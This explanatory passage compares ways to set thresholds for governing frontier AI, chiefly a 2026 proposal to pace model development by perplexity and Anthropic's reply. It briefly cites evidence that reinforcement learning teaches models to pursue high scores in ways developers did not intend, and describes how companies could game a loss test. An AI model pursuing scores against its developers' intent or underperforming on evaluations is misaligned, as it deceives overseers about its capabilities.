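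Total spending on research, including experiments and reinforcement learning, would be a better guide to who is likely to make the next advance. It would also avoid having to decide which operations belong to which model, although companies could then argue about what counts as research. Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would escape the heavier duties in California and New York, even if it trained the largest model in the world.

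Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with a risk index made up of several measures. The index could catch a dangerous model that used little compute. But if developers released 200 models one year and 2,000 the next, the top 5% would grow from 10 models to 100, even if all the extra ones were tiny. Heim and Koessler mention the option of covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. This avoids that problem and keeps attention on the leading models, but a model that was worrying last year can fall below the threshold without becoming any safer.

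### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what a model learns from its compute instead of the compute itself. His measure is *perplexity*, a pretrained model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, which it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that test. With natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations.

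*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a series of limits and to cross each one only after their monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

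The proposal solves much of the erosion problem. If a better pretraining method reaches the same loss with a hundredth of the compute, the model still hits the same limit. For this reason, a METR researcher in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, though the researcher is unsure it is the right one.

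Unlike the laws, Pachocki's proposal is a gate. It doesn't depend on abilities appearing at a loss of exactly 0.76, because companies could set limits early and leave a margin. But a rare skill can appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly, and OpenAI learned what its models could do at 0.76 only after building them. The first company to go lower will be able to predict its model's loss much more accurately than its abilities.

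Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 as equal because both have a loss of about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

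Kaplan also warns that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The case for that danger depends partly on evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. But companies would certainly have the incentive, since reinforcement learning would be the main way left to improve a model that had reached its limit.

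His remaining objections concern measurement. Each company uses its own code, so a loss of 0.8 may mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared set of test documents would help, as long as companies measured loss per character, because loss per token depends on how finely each model divides the text.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to look worse. A company could leave most code out of pretraining so that the model scores poorly on the code test, then teach it to program in a later stage that the test doesn't cover.

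Compute has a practical advantage because companies have to reserve it before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that EU legislators rely on this when they require companies to notify regulators once they know a model will cross the threshold. Firms that rent out chips can check the amount of compute without seeing the model. A company can forecast a model's loss from smaller experiments, but outsiders can't confirm the result without access to the trained model and the test. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays on pacing names an outside verifier. Kaplan's post does include evaluators who work inside the companies, and they could at least check that a company had tested the same model it trained.
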